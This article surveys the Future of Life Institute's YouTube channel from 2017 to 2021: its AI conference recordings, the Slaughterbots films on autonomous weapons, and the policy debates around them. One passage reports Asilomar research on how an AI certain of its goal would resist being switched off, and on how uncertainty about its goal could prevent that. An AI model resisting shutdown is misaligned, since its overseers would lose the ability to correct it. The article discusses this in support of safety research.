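# The Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel, 2017 to 2021

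## The Institute, its channel, and the conference recordings of 2017 and 2019

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It gives research grants, lobbies governments and the United Nations, and tries to inform the public. According to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded it in 2014: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; and Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The YouTube channel is part of FLI's effort to inform the public. Between 2017 and 2021, FLI used it to publish recordings of its invitation-only AI conferences, two short films against autonomous weapons (the first was *Slaughterbots*, in 2017), and interviews in which staff member Lucas Perry questioned researchers about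 AI safety.

Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2017 and had a core team of six, including Perry. In its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*, FLI reported spending $2 million, all of it from donors. Most of the money went to research teams. The outreach money went mainly into the website and educational videos.

Kumar (2018), in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter*, described the channel as the place for videos from conferences and workshops and videos FLI had presented at the United Nations. The newsletter lists regular release days for FLI's two podcasts but none for YouTube, which suggests that FLI treated the channel as a place to put footage it already had.

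The channel's size in those years is hard to establish. FLI's annual report for 2017 gives a figure of 50,000 followers across its social media channels, with no separate number for YouTube subscribers. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) includes neither a subscriber count nor a channel-wide view total. An unofficial mirror of the channel page shows 99,100 subscribers, but it is undated, so the number can't be tied to 2017 or 2021. Without a dated total, only figures for individual videos are useful.

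Much of what FLI recorded concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intelligence "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value.

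FLI held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and its second, Beneficial AI 2017, in January 2017 at Asilomar, a retreat on the Californian coast. Geneticists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for altering DNA, and Cade Metz opened his WIRED report on the FLI conference with that parallel. A two-day workshop for FLI's research grant holders preceded the main conference, which lasted two and a half days. In its annual report, FLI gave the attendance as 146, including Elon Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The *FLI December 2017 Newsletter* gives the figure as "over 200", and FLI does not explain the difference.

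The meeting also produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements about research, ethics and longer-term risk. FLI had distilled them beforehand from a long list of existing views, as it explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), and the guests then argued over and edited them. More than 1,200 AI researchers had signed the principles by the time of FLI's annual report.

### Which sessions became public

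The conferences ran under an informal confidentiality rule that FLI called the FrieNDA, a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Under this rule, FLI would post a video or a set of slides only if the speaker approved, according to *Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's web page for the event (Conn, 2017). Conn expected to post "almost everything" eventually.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that conference policy also discouraged guests from giving blow-by-blow accounts of who said what, so that people wouldn't worry about how others might report them. His notes therefore give arguments mostly without names. The channel's recordings identify the speakers but include only what they were happy to release.

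On Conn's schedule, nearly every talk and panel at the main conference has a "video" mark. The marked sessions include the opening talks on AI, economics and law, the panels on automation and jobs, a fireside chat with Kahneman about happiness, the sessions on how to create human-level AI and on superintelligence, and Sunday morning's panels on policy, law and ethics. The two talks without the mark are by Shane Legg of DeepMind and Heather Roff, who worked on autonomous weapons and governance at Oxford. Both also sat on panels that FLI posted, so they still appear on the channel.

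None of the workshop's sessions, by contrast, has a video mark. Most of the talks have slides, so an outsider can see roughly what Stuart Russell of Berkeley presented on value learning, or what Paul Christiano and Percy Liang presented on control and uncertainty. The panels have no slides. One discussed whether an AI that improves itself would take off fast, slowly or not at all. Another, a "red-team" panel meant to look for ways things could fail, discussed what could go wrong with AGI and how to avoid it. Its members were Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, Eric Drexler of MIT, Jan Leike of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, Liang of Stanford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Conn's page gives the panel's title and the five names, but not what they said.

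Conn does not explain the gap. The simplest explanation, though it is a guess, is that FLI never meant to publish the workshop on video, which would fit its practice two years later. A speaker's refusal might well explain a missing mark on a single talk, but it is much less likely that every speaker at a two-day workshop refused separately.

Alexander's notes describe some of the alignment research discussed that week. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer rewards a system for getting closer to a goal, and the system learns behaviour that earns the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and infers what goal would explain it. This looks attractive for learning human values, which nobody can write down clearly. But people often act against their own values, and they may not have a single function that they maximise. A machine that assumed they had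 one could predict human behaviour very well and still form a monstrous picture of human morality.

A related proposal at the conference was to leave the machine unsure about its own goal, so that it would treat each reward as evidence of what people want rather than as the thing they want. Alexander explains how this could make a machine easier to shut down. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist the off switch, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. An uncertain machine can reason that the person reaching for the switch probably understands human values better than it does, and so has some good reason for switching it off. The technical people Alexander spoke to thought this was possible, but they expected it to require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. He doesn't say whose idea it was, but Russell is an obvious candidate. FLI's annual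 report lists a 2017 paper by Russell and three colleagues, "The off-switch game", and his main-conference talk is on the channel.

Alexander also thought the conference was partly "a coming-out party" for people who worked on AI safety. The audience especially liked a talk that called for an end to the taboo around such work. Its speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in it from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. As Alexander saw it, FLI invited people to hear about jobs and autonomous weapons and put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so that eminent sceptics could listen without embarrassment. He thought this gave everyone the impression that everyone agreed on the value of alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". His remark is a reason for caution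 in using the recordings as evidence of expert opinion in 2017, since they show what prominent people were willing to say about AI risk in front of their peers and let FLI publish.

### "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?"

The recording that drew the most viewers was made that Saturday afternoon, January 7. Tegmark chaired a panel of nine: Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Tallinn, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil of Google, the author Sam Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Musk and Tallinn were also among the conference's sponsors. Harris listed the panel on his website on January 30, under *Superintelligence* (2017). On February 2, FLI promoted five videos in its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The panel came first, followed by talks by Bostrom, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the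 law scholar Matt Scherer.

According to Pepping (2017), in *AI Superintelligence*, the panellists first spent about three minutes answering quick questions with "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". They then discussed timescales, how to slow things down, risks and what to do about them, and finally the upsides.

The Marketing AI Institute's blog for marketers has the fullest written account of the quick answers. Everyone on stage thought superintelligence was possible. When asked whether it would happen, they all immediately said yes, except for Musk, who was plainly joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably". Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it.

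The blog also reconstructs the reasoning behind the agreement. In its account, intelligence is an engineering problem, so something other than a brain can have it. Processing power can keep growing, given the right technology and enough time. Finally, a machine that reaches roughly human level may be able to improve itself, and would then get smarter quickly. A listener could accept the first two steps and doubt the last, and the panel divided over the last.

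Several panellists expected years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, while others expected days. Musk said that once an AI is as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it could be a matter of days before it is smarter than all of humanity together. Selman thought AI would pass human level in a number of areas but not in all of them at once, which he called "an uneven process". Musk's estimate has no starting point if a system is far beyond people at some things while still behind at others.

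Kurzweil made a related point from the optimistic side, which Big Think quoted with a timestamp for the recording. He said people dismiss each advance, such as those in chess, Go and self-driving cars, as not really AI. He predicted that they will do the same with AGI, and that by the time the argument dies down, AGI will have been around for a few years.

Harris argued that people tend to relax when they hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away because they assume that is enough time to learn how to build it safely, though nobody knows how long that takes. This is a good argument against treating a distant date as proof of safety, but it does not show that the work has to start now, because that depends on how much anyone can usefully do before the technology exists. Alexander thought an early start would help with the proposal about uncertain goals, since it would have to be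 built into the field's methods. Harris also pointed out that people suffer now from having too little intelligence to cure diseases such as cancer.

Musk thought civilisation would either reach superintelligence or end, and he wanted people to work out what kind of world with superintelligence they would like to live in. He thought a good outcome required a fast connection between brain and computer. He argued that phones and computers already make people part machine, but that the link is slow and people would need a high-bandwidth interface to the cortex to keep up. A good outcome also required that anyone who wants AI can have it, since a small group with such powers could become dictators. Chalmers raised a separate worry about a future in which AI dominates the world and nothing in it is conscious. Big Think covered this worry in its own article, listed on the site's *Jaan Tallinn*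 topic page.

FLI reported "over 300K views" for the panel in its annual report for 2017, so the count probably dates from early 2018. That is a lot for an unedited conference session, but less than half the views of a short video in which Tegmark condensed ideas from his book *Life 3.0* for MinutePhysics, a science channel. That video had more than 700,000 views at the time of the report.

The press coverage was favorable but not very careful. Big Think mostly quoted the panelists, mistook the panel's title for the name of the conference, and placed DeepMind at MIT when it belonged to Google. The Marketing AI Institute drew lessons for companies about first-mover advantage. Neither assessed the quality of the discussion. Chalmers, on *video*, the page of his website that lists his recorded conversations, called it "very male and very crowded" and added, "Despite the cast, it didn't really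 work."

He doesn't elaborate, but the likely timing supports him. The last remark that Big Think quotes comes just before the 52-minute mark. If the session ran for an hour, nine people had less than seven minutes each to cover timing, slowing down, risks and upsides. Musk spoke of days and Selman of an uneven process, so someone needed to press them on whether they were describing the same event. The written accounts don't show that anyone did. Viewers who wanted a longer argument had to watch the solo talks. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017*, a list of favourites from that February by a viewer called pinouchon, put talks by Bostrom, Bengio, Russell and Yann LeCun ahead of the famous panel.

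The sessions on jobs drew their own audience. The MIT economist Andrew McAfee said at Asilomar, "I am less concerned with Terminator scenarios," because on current trends people would rise up before the machines did. Metz reported the remark, and it was shared on the discussion forum MetaFilter in *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017). McAfee's own institute at MIT featured his talk in MIT IDE's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), which summarized his account of how mid-level jobs had hollowed out over forty years.

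### Puerto Rico, 2019

FLI's next conference, Beneficial AGI 2019, focused openly on longer-term AI rather than nearer-term subjects. It took place in Puerto Rico in the first week of January, and FLI described the preparations in its annual report as its largest undertaking of 2018. Gronlund (2019) explained in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that FLI wanted to look further ahead because many groups had formed to keep present-day AI safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which sent several researchers, described the aim in much the same words in CSER (2019).

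FLI surveyed the participants and organised a series of short panels on the questions that divided them most: whether we should build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether we would prefer AGI to be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. Tegmark's 2017 panel had discussed whether superintelligence would come and how fast, whereas the speakers on these panels had to say what they wanted.

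The format had also changed. Most of these panels lasted twenty minutes and had three or four speakers and a moderator, so each speaker got about as much time as on the crowded stage at Asilomar, but the whole panel discussed one question. Each panel also included at least one woman. The panel on whether to build superintelligence had Tiejun Huang of Peking University, Tanya Singh of the Future of Humanity Institute, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and John Havens of the engineers' association IEEE. The panel on control had Gaia Dempsey of the company 7th Future, El Mahdi El Mhamdi of the Swiss university EPFL and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford.

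Huang's presence also suggests that the conference had become more international. Alexander noticed in 2017 that the guests were mostly Americans and Europeans with few contacts among Chinese or Russian AI researchers, which would be a handicap if anyone needed to defuse an arms race. The 2019 programme included speakers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese company Tencent and Russia's Higher School of Economics, and a talk by Brian Tse titled "Towards a global community of shared future in AGI". All of these talks are on video.

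The Sunday morning sessions were technical. Bengio, who had spoken at Asilomar about creating human-level AI, gave a talk on the remaining challenges in reaching AGI, then debated possible paths to it with Bostrom, Irina Higgins of DeepMind and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Rohin Shah of Berkeley, whom Perry also interviewed for FLI's podcast, surveyed the research agendas in AGI safety. A panel on priorities followed, with speakers from four groups that had different ones. These sessions are probably more useful to someone new to the field than anything from 2017, because a survey of the competing approaches comes right before a panel of people who work on them.

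The FrieNDA still applied, and the division between public and private material was nearly the same. Gronlund states that there are no videos from the two-day workshop. Slides exist for most of its talks, including Leike's on scalable agent alignment and Amanda Askell's on amplification and debate. Shah took part in a debate on whether future AGI systems will optimise a single long-term goal, which has neither slides nor video. But this time FLI posted two main-conference talks that summarised the workshop, David Krueger's on the technical side and Jessica Cussins's on strategy.

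A few main sessions are missing too. A four-way debate about the best scenario for the arrival of AGI has no video mark beside it. The summary of the polls doesn't have one either, so viewers can watch panels on the most divisive questions without learning how the participants had split. The 2019 recordings have no dated view count, either on Gronlund's page or in FLI's annual report from that February, so it is unclear how many people watched them.

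Some of the 2017 speakers have since become more important to the subject. Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Sam Altman, who sat on the panel about AI and law, is chief executive of OpenAI. Hassabis was head of Google DeepMind in January 2026, when he and Amodei debated the timing of AGI in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). LeCun, who spoke at Asilomar for Facebook, has founded AMI Labs. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he rates an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

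The channel therefore has recordings of several of these people discussing human-level AI years before the present race. A historian can compare the two destinations Musk described in 2017 with the risk estimate of up to 20 percent that Axios now attributes to him. The channel has less of Amodei. FLI posted the panel on which he discussed a technical research agenda, but his other panel, on what could go wrong with AGI, was part of the workshop.

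## Slaughterbots, the 2017 film on autonomous weapons

*Slaughterbots*, a fictional film of just under eight minutes released in November 2017, drew FLI's largest audience between 2017 and 2021. It depicts a near future in which cheap, palm-sized drones find and kill people without anyone steering them. FLI funded the film to build support for an international ban on autonomous weapons.

Governments have never agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film, uses what he calls the UN definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he compares such a weapon to a chess program. People write and start the program, but they don't choose its moves. Likewise, whoever launches an autonomous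 weapon doesn't know exactly whom it will attack, because that depends on what its camera picks up later. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones because a person flies them. Russell also leaves out antimissile systems, which operate autonomously but shoot at missiles rather than people.

In Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?* (2019), a former US defence official distinguished AI that could choose and revise its own objectives from narrower systems designed for specific missions, and did not want to rule out the narrower systems. Russell called this "just a deflection tactic", since a narrow system can still carry out a genocidal order. The drones in the film are narrow in this sense.

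Governments discuss limits on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive injury or to strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its members first took up the issue in Geneva in 2014. They work by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

### How the film was made

Russell addressed the CCW as an AI expert in 2015. Campaigners at the time worried a lot about accidents, such as a machine mistaking a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Russell came to see that focus as a strategic mistake, because it drew attention away from how the weapons would change war. His own argument was that if nobody has to steer each weapon, one person can launch a million of them, and a small, cheap weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction. By his account, the talk made him popular with the ambassadors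 of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

Others had not understood the message either. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder, 2017), Russell described meeting a very senior US defence official, who said that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that, and he thought a video would make his actual concern clear.

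Russell wrote a one-page treatment and then happened to meet people from Space Digital, a British film and effects company, who could produce a film. They wrote and revised a script, and Russell said that little of his treatment survived. The idea of a chief executive launching a product came entirely from the company. Once they had roughly agreed on a script, FLI provided the funding. The director, Stewart Sugg, gives FLI a larger role on his *VIRAL SHORT* page, where he writes that it commissioned the film, but Russell's account is more detailed.

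The Future of Life Institute's accounts do not list a budget for the film. The institute spent about $520,000 on outreach and education in 2017, 26 percent of its total spending, which also covered the website, so the film probably cost much less.

The team had been calling the weapons "drones". Russell said this upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. So the team tried to imagine what people would call the weapons once they were common. Russell thought the production company had suggested "slaughterbots" as one of 10 or 15 candidates.

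Effects artists generated every drone in the film by computer, including the one that sits in the chief executive's hand. The crew filmed some street scenes in Edinburgh, where they could find empty streets on a Sunday morning.

### The plot

The film opens in the style of a phone launch, with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, on stage showing a live audience a tiny drone that can recognise faces and dodge attempts to catch it. After a few tricks, the drone flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. VICE noted in its review that the audience claps and laughs along.

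Next, he plays footage of the drones killing a group of people and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys". He points out that the drones have the same kinds of cameras and facial recognition as phones and social media apps. He then moves on to larger orders, declaring nuclear weapons obsolete and saying that $25 million worth of drones could kill half a city.

The film then moves from the stage to a series of drone attacks. A swarm breaks into the US Capitol and kills senators on only one side of the aisle. Other drones attack university students in several countries, targeting those who campaign for human rights. NTD's *Viral Killer Drones Video Gives Humanity a Dire Look at the Misuse* describes students diving between desks as drones enter their classroom. Armed police patrol deserted streets, and nobody knows who sent the drones.

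In the last forty seconds, Russell speaks to the camera. He says the film is "more than just speculation", because it shows what would result from combining and shrinking existing technologies. He adds that AI could benefit humanity enormously, even in defence, but that allowing machines to choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He says thousands of his fellow researchers agree, and warns that "the window to act is closing fast". Common Dreams (2017) quoted most of this appeal in its report on the film.

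### The screening in Geneva

The film went online on Sunday, November 12, 2017. The next day, Russell presented it at the UN's Palais des Nations in Geneva, at a side event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The campaign had invited delegates and interested journalists to the event in *States convene to discuss killer robots*. The event was held alongside the first formal meeting on autonomous weapons of a CCW group of governmental experts, which opened the same day. More than 70 countries took part in that meeting, according to Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*.

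Russell's presentation angered the Russian ambassador, who asked why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI made the opposite mistake and thought the film's fictional chief executive was giving a real presentation.

The week of talks ended with an agreement to continue them. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda came out in favour of a ban, bringing the number of supporters to 22, but the film is unlikely to have changed their policies within days. The campaign was disappointed with the outcome. Russell called it a small victory because any country could have stopped the talks, and he named Russia as the most likely to try. A little over a year later, Tegmark wrote in his message for the Future of Life Institute's 2018 annual report that the CCW effort had "collapsed".

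### Audience, prize and press

The smaller published audience figures are YouTube counts. They appear in NTD's news story, the opening of a critique reprinted as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), and Blaxell's 2022 article in *Real Life Terminators*. The larger figures are FLI's own estimates for all platforms combined.

| Date | Views | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
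| Late November 2017 | Over 1.3 million | YouTube | NTD |
| December 22, 2017 | Over 2 million | Not stated, probably YouTube | CNAS |
| January 18, 2018 | Over 35 million | All platforms | Future of Life Institute, December 2017 newsletter |
| Probably early 2018 | Around 60 million | All platforms | Future of Life Institute, 2017 annual report |
| February 2019 | An estimated 70 million | All platforms | Future of Life Institute, 2018 annual report |
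| August 11, 2022 | Nearly 3.5 million | YouTube | Blaxell |

The YouTube count covers one upload, while FLI's estimate includes copies that other people posted elsewhere, which probably explains most of the gap between the two. FLI wrote that dozens of organisations, "if not hundreds", had shared the film. Sites also define a view differently, and some count a few seconds of a video that plays automatically in a feed.

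FLI has not published its method, so nobody outside can check which sites it included or how it dealt with those short plays. The estimate also grew unevenly, by about 25 million between the newsletter and the annual report for the same year, then by only 10 million in all of 2018. The film may have had a late surge, or FLI may have found more copies or changed how it counted. It is safer to read 70 million as the number of times the film started playing than as the number of people who watched it to the end.

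The film's YouTube views may not all belong to FLI's channel. NTD took its screenshot from an account called Stop Autonomous Weapons, whereas Blaxell attributes the video to FLI. FLI counted 63 million views worldwide for its videos in 2017, about 60 million of them for *Slaughterbots*. The Asilomar panel on superintelligence had drawn only a few hundred thousand.

The film also won a gold medal for best viral film at the Cannes Corporate Media & TV Awards, a competition for corporate films and television that is unrelated to the Cannes Film Festival.

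Press coverage was wide and mostly friendly. FLI counted about 100 articles on the film, and CNN, the *Washington Post*, Fox News and the *Guardian* covered it. CNN's writer suggested it was perhaps the most nightmarish, dystopian film of the year, but thought the debate had become sensationalistic, since campaigners who once wrote about "armed quadcopters" now warned of "slaughterbots". NTD wrongly described Elon Musk and Bill Gates as leading AI researchers. Russell noticed that newspapers covering autonomous weapons gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator with stills from the film, which was close to what he had wanted. In 2018, FLI received more than 60 requests to use the film or clips from it in documentaries, classrooms and museum displays.

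### The dispute with Paul Scharre

The most serious criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had led the working group behind the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017, he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Russell replied in the magazine in January 2018 with three people from FLI, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Scharre answered the following month.

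Scharre agreed that the technology existed. He objected to four of the film's assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

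Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones, and he thought even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He proposed several layers of defence against the film's larger drones, which blast a way in for the others. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. The navy had a laser that could bring down one drone at a time, and defensive swarms would have to be in place nearly everywhere that someone might attack.

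Russell's argument is stronger, at least for the attacks in the film. A military base can put up barriers because its commanders expect to be attacked, but a university can't protect every classroom all the time. Weaver (2017), a computer security researcher outside the dispute, made a similar point in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*. He noted that the military was at least studying how to stop swarms, while nobody was doing comparable work for cities, where police can't open fire with lasers or bullets and a million-dollar system costs too much. Unlike FLI, which hoped for a ban, he thought the weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to pay for civilian defences.

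The argument about mass production was mostly about motive. Russell and his co-authors still found it plausible that these weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Russell argues that once software makes the decision to kill, an attacker can use many more weapons with almost no additional people, just as Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. A swarm could also kill everyone of a certain age or ethnic group in a city and leave the buildings standing, and an attacker could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. A government might want such a weapon for these reasons, but they don't establish that one would build it for mass killing, which Scharre doubted.

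On terrorism, the two sides agreed more than their headlines suggest. Scharre thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he pointed to 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify talk of mass destruction. Russell also expected small groups to get small numbers of drones, and he saw little reason for them to use autonomy, because human pilots would do better with a few dozen. The two sides disagreed over whether large numbers would ever leak out of a state's arsenal, which depends on whether states build large numbers.

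Scharre argued that a treaty ban wouldn't stop terrorists from making crude weapons, and that it might not cover the drones in the film, because they choose their victims quite precisely. The second objection is a good one against a ban that rests on the danger of hitting the wrong people, but it is much weaker against Russell, who fears the weapons partly because they can pick out the people an attacker wants dead.

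Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are low-tech and some people still make them, but the treaty keeps large quantities off the market, and chemical companies have to check who is placing big orders. Tegmark preferred the example of the biological weapons ban, which he credited with creating a powerful stigma despite some cheating. That example is weaker, because Russell himself considered the treaty's lack of verification a big weakness, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty on a huge scale.

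Robert Marks, an engineer who took Scharre's side in Mind Matters, thought treaties were useful only "among the honorable". Scharre became more open to them. He told Breaking Defense in 2019 that autonomous weapons were generally hard to control by treaty, since an inspector can't see from the outside whether a tank needs a person's permission to fire, and its owner can change the software after the inspection. But he thought the kind of ban Russell wanted was "actually more feasible". Nobody could approve a million targets by hand, so a swarm that size must be autonomous, and no country could hide the production of millions of drones.

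In the introduction to his February 2018 reply, published by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree about how politics and institutions would respond. Lucas Perry later interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

### What later events have borne out

Russell was right about production numbers. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Russia sends cheap drones into Ukraine every night to overwhelm its defences. But most military drones still need human control, and both armies use them for reconnaissance, battle and bombardment. So far, Scharre has been right to doubt that governments would build tiny drones for mass killing.

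Scharre was also right that countermeasures would come. Both sides in Ukraine jam the link between a drone and its pilot, or find and attack the pilot. These countermeasures make autonomy more valuable, because a drone that needs no pilot has no link to jam, as Weaver had warned in 2017. Russia's strategy is to send more drones than the defenders can handle, and a defence that works well against one drone may do little against hundreds.

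The technology is now close to what the film depicts. Choussat (2026) wrote in July that most of what a slaughterbot needs already exists, and that fist-sized aircraft and the ability to track people are both in use at the front, but he still described miniature autonomous weapons as about to arrive. In some Ukrainian systems a person sets the target and the machines do the rest, which does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon that Russell uses. A larger weapon may already have met it. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones, about the size of a dinner plate, autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years looks far too long. Anyone who took the film as a forecast for the next few years was also wrong, but Russell had told Crowder only that a wartime crash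 programme could probably produce such weapons in less than two years.

Armed groups have done roughly what Scharre predicted. In January 2024, the militia Kataib Hezbollah killed three US service members in Jordan with a drone, the first recorded American deaths from an enemy drone, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. No known attack resembles the anonymous massacres in the film.

No one yet knows whether a treaty would help, because the governments that matter most have not wanted one. In 2017, Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. By 2022, 30 countries supported one, but the United States and Russia were blocking any discussion of a binding agreement. Tegmark had tried another approach in late 2019, when he invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered a ban on small weapons aimed at people.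 This would cover the drones in *Slaughterbots* but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against the size limit and a black market to emerge.

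## The 2021 sequel, Slaughterbots – if human: kill()

On November 30, 2021, four years after *Slaughterbots*, FLI released a second short film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*. The subtitle imitates a line of code that instructs a machine to kill whatever it recognises as human. FLI timed the release for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on December 13. CCW governments hold a review conference about every five years, and campaigners wanted them to agree at this one to negotiate a treaty.

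The first film followed one fictional product from its launch to the massacres. The sequel, produced by Space Film & VFX, cuts between fictional news clips. Drones and armed robots use facial recognition to kill protesters and police, assassinate scientists and help rob banks, according to Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021). Fictional developers and military leaders insist that the weapons are purely military and can't fall into the wrong hands.

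Many of the scenes have precedents in real news, which David Hambling traced in a Forbes article that also ran as AMU's *‘If Human, Kill’*. A gun in a parked car shoots voters at a polling station, much like the weapon that reportedly killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020. Four-legged robots with assault rifles rob a bank, and a manufacturer had just shown a robot dog with a sniper rifle, though Hambling points out that it was not autonomous. The precedents therefore make the film's hardware believable, but they are weaker evidence that machines will soon choose the victims.

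Tegmark told Axios that the weapons in the film would "mainly" be used "by civilians on civilians", because they are small and cheap enough to spread. Scharre had attacked the first film on this point, among others. Tegmark's claim and the sequel's small group of bank robbers are also hard to reconcile with Russell's doubt that small groups would have much use for autonomy.

Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, gave a reason such a group might want autonomy anyway. In November 2021, attackers had tried and failed to kill the Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, with a small explosive drone. Jones argued that an autonomous drone would have been much harder to stop and harder to blame on anyone. This argument is plausible for assassins but less persuasive for bank robbers, who have to collect the money in person. Jones's further claim, that al-Kadhimi would probably have died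 if the drone had been autonomous, is a guess.

### The Red Cross proposal

The film ends with a way to prevent all this, which FLI took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps develop the laws of war. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the statement in which the ICRC put this proposal to the CCW's expert group on August 3, 2021.

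The ICRC worried mainly that the user doesn't choose the specific target, the same worry behind Russell's chess comparison. The weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target, so the user may not be able to predict or limit the effects.

The ICRC wanted new, legally binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force directly to people. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. They could attack only certain objects, such as those military by nature, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It thought these rules were in line with what armed forces already did.

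FLI put the ban on targeting people at the centre of its campaign. Such a ban would cover nearly every attack in both films while still allowing systems that shoot down missiles. Unlike the 2019 Boston compromise, it also has no size limit that manufacturers could try to stretch. The distinction between people and objects is not always clear, though, because a weapon that recognises military trucks is aimed at objects with people inside them.

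It is harder to see how a treaty between governments would stop criminals. Tegmark told Hambling that a ban would encourage drone manufacturers to vet their large customers. Vetting might well stop someone from buying a million drones, which was Russell's original fear. It would do much less to stop a gang that needs four robots, so it suits the first film's scenario better than the sequel's. Hambling also noted that much of the technology is already public.

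### The companion videos

FLI published two longer videos within days of the film. In *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) announced a panel discussion with Tegmark, Russell, Maya Brehm of the ICRC and Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Tegmark and Russell were to cover the technology, Moyes the campaigners' view and Brehm the ICRC's recommendation.

The other video was a "deep dive" interview with Tegmark, Russell and Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist who led FLI's work on autonomous weapons. Javorsky explained the film's purpose and policy goals. Russell argued that even well-meaning governments would be worse off if they used the weapons, and Tegmark related the issue to good and bad uses of technology more broadly.

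FLI's own pages give different dates for the panel and the interview. *If Human* lists the panel's release as December 1, while *Press Materials* lists it as December 3. Both give December 2 for the interview, but *The ideas behind ‘Slaughterbots’* (2021) gives December 4.

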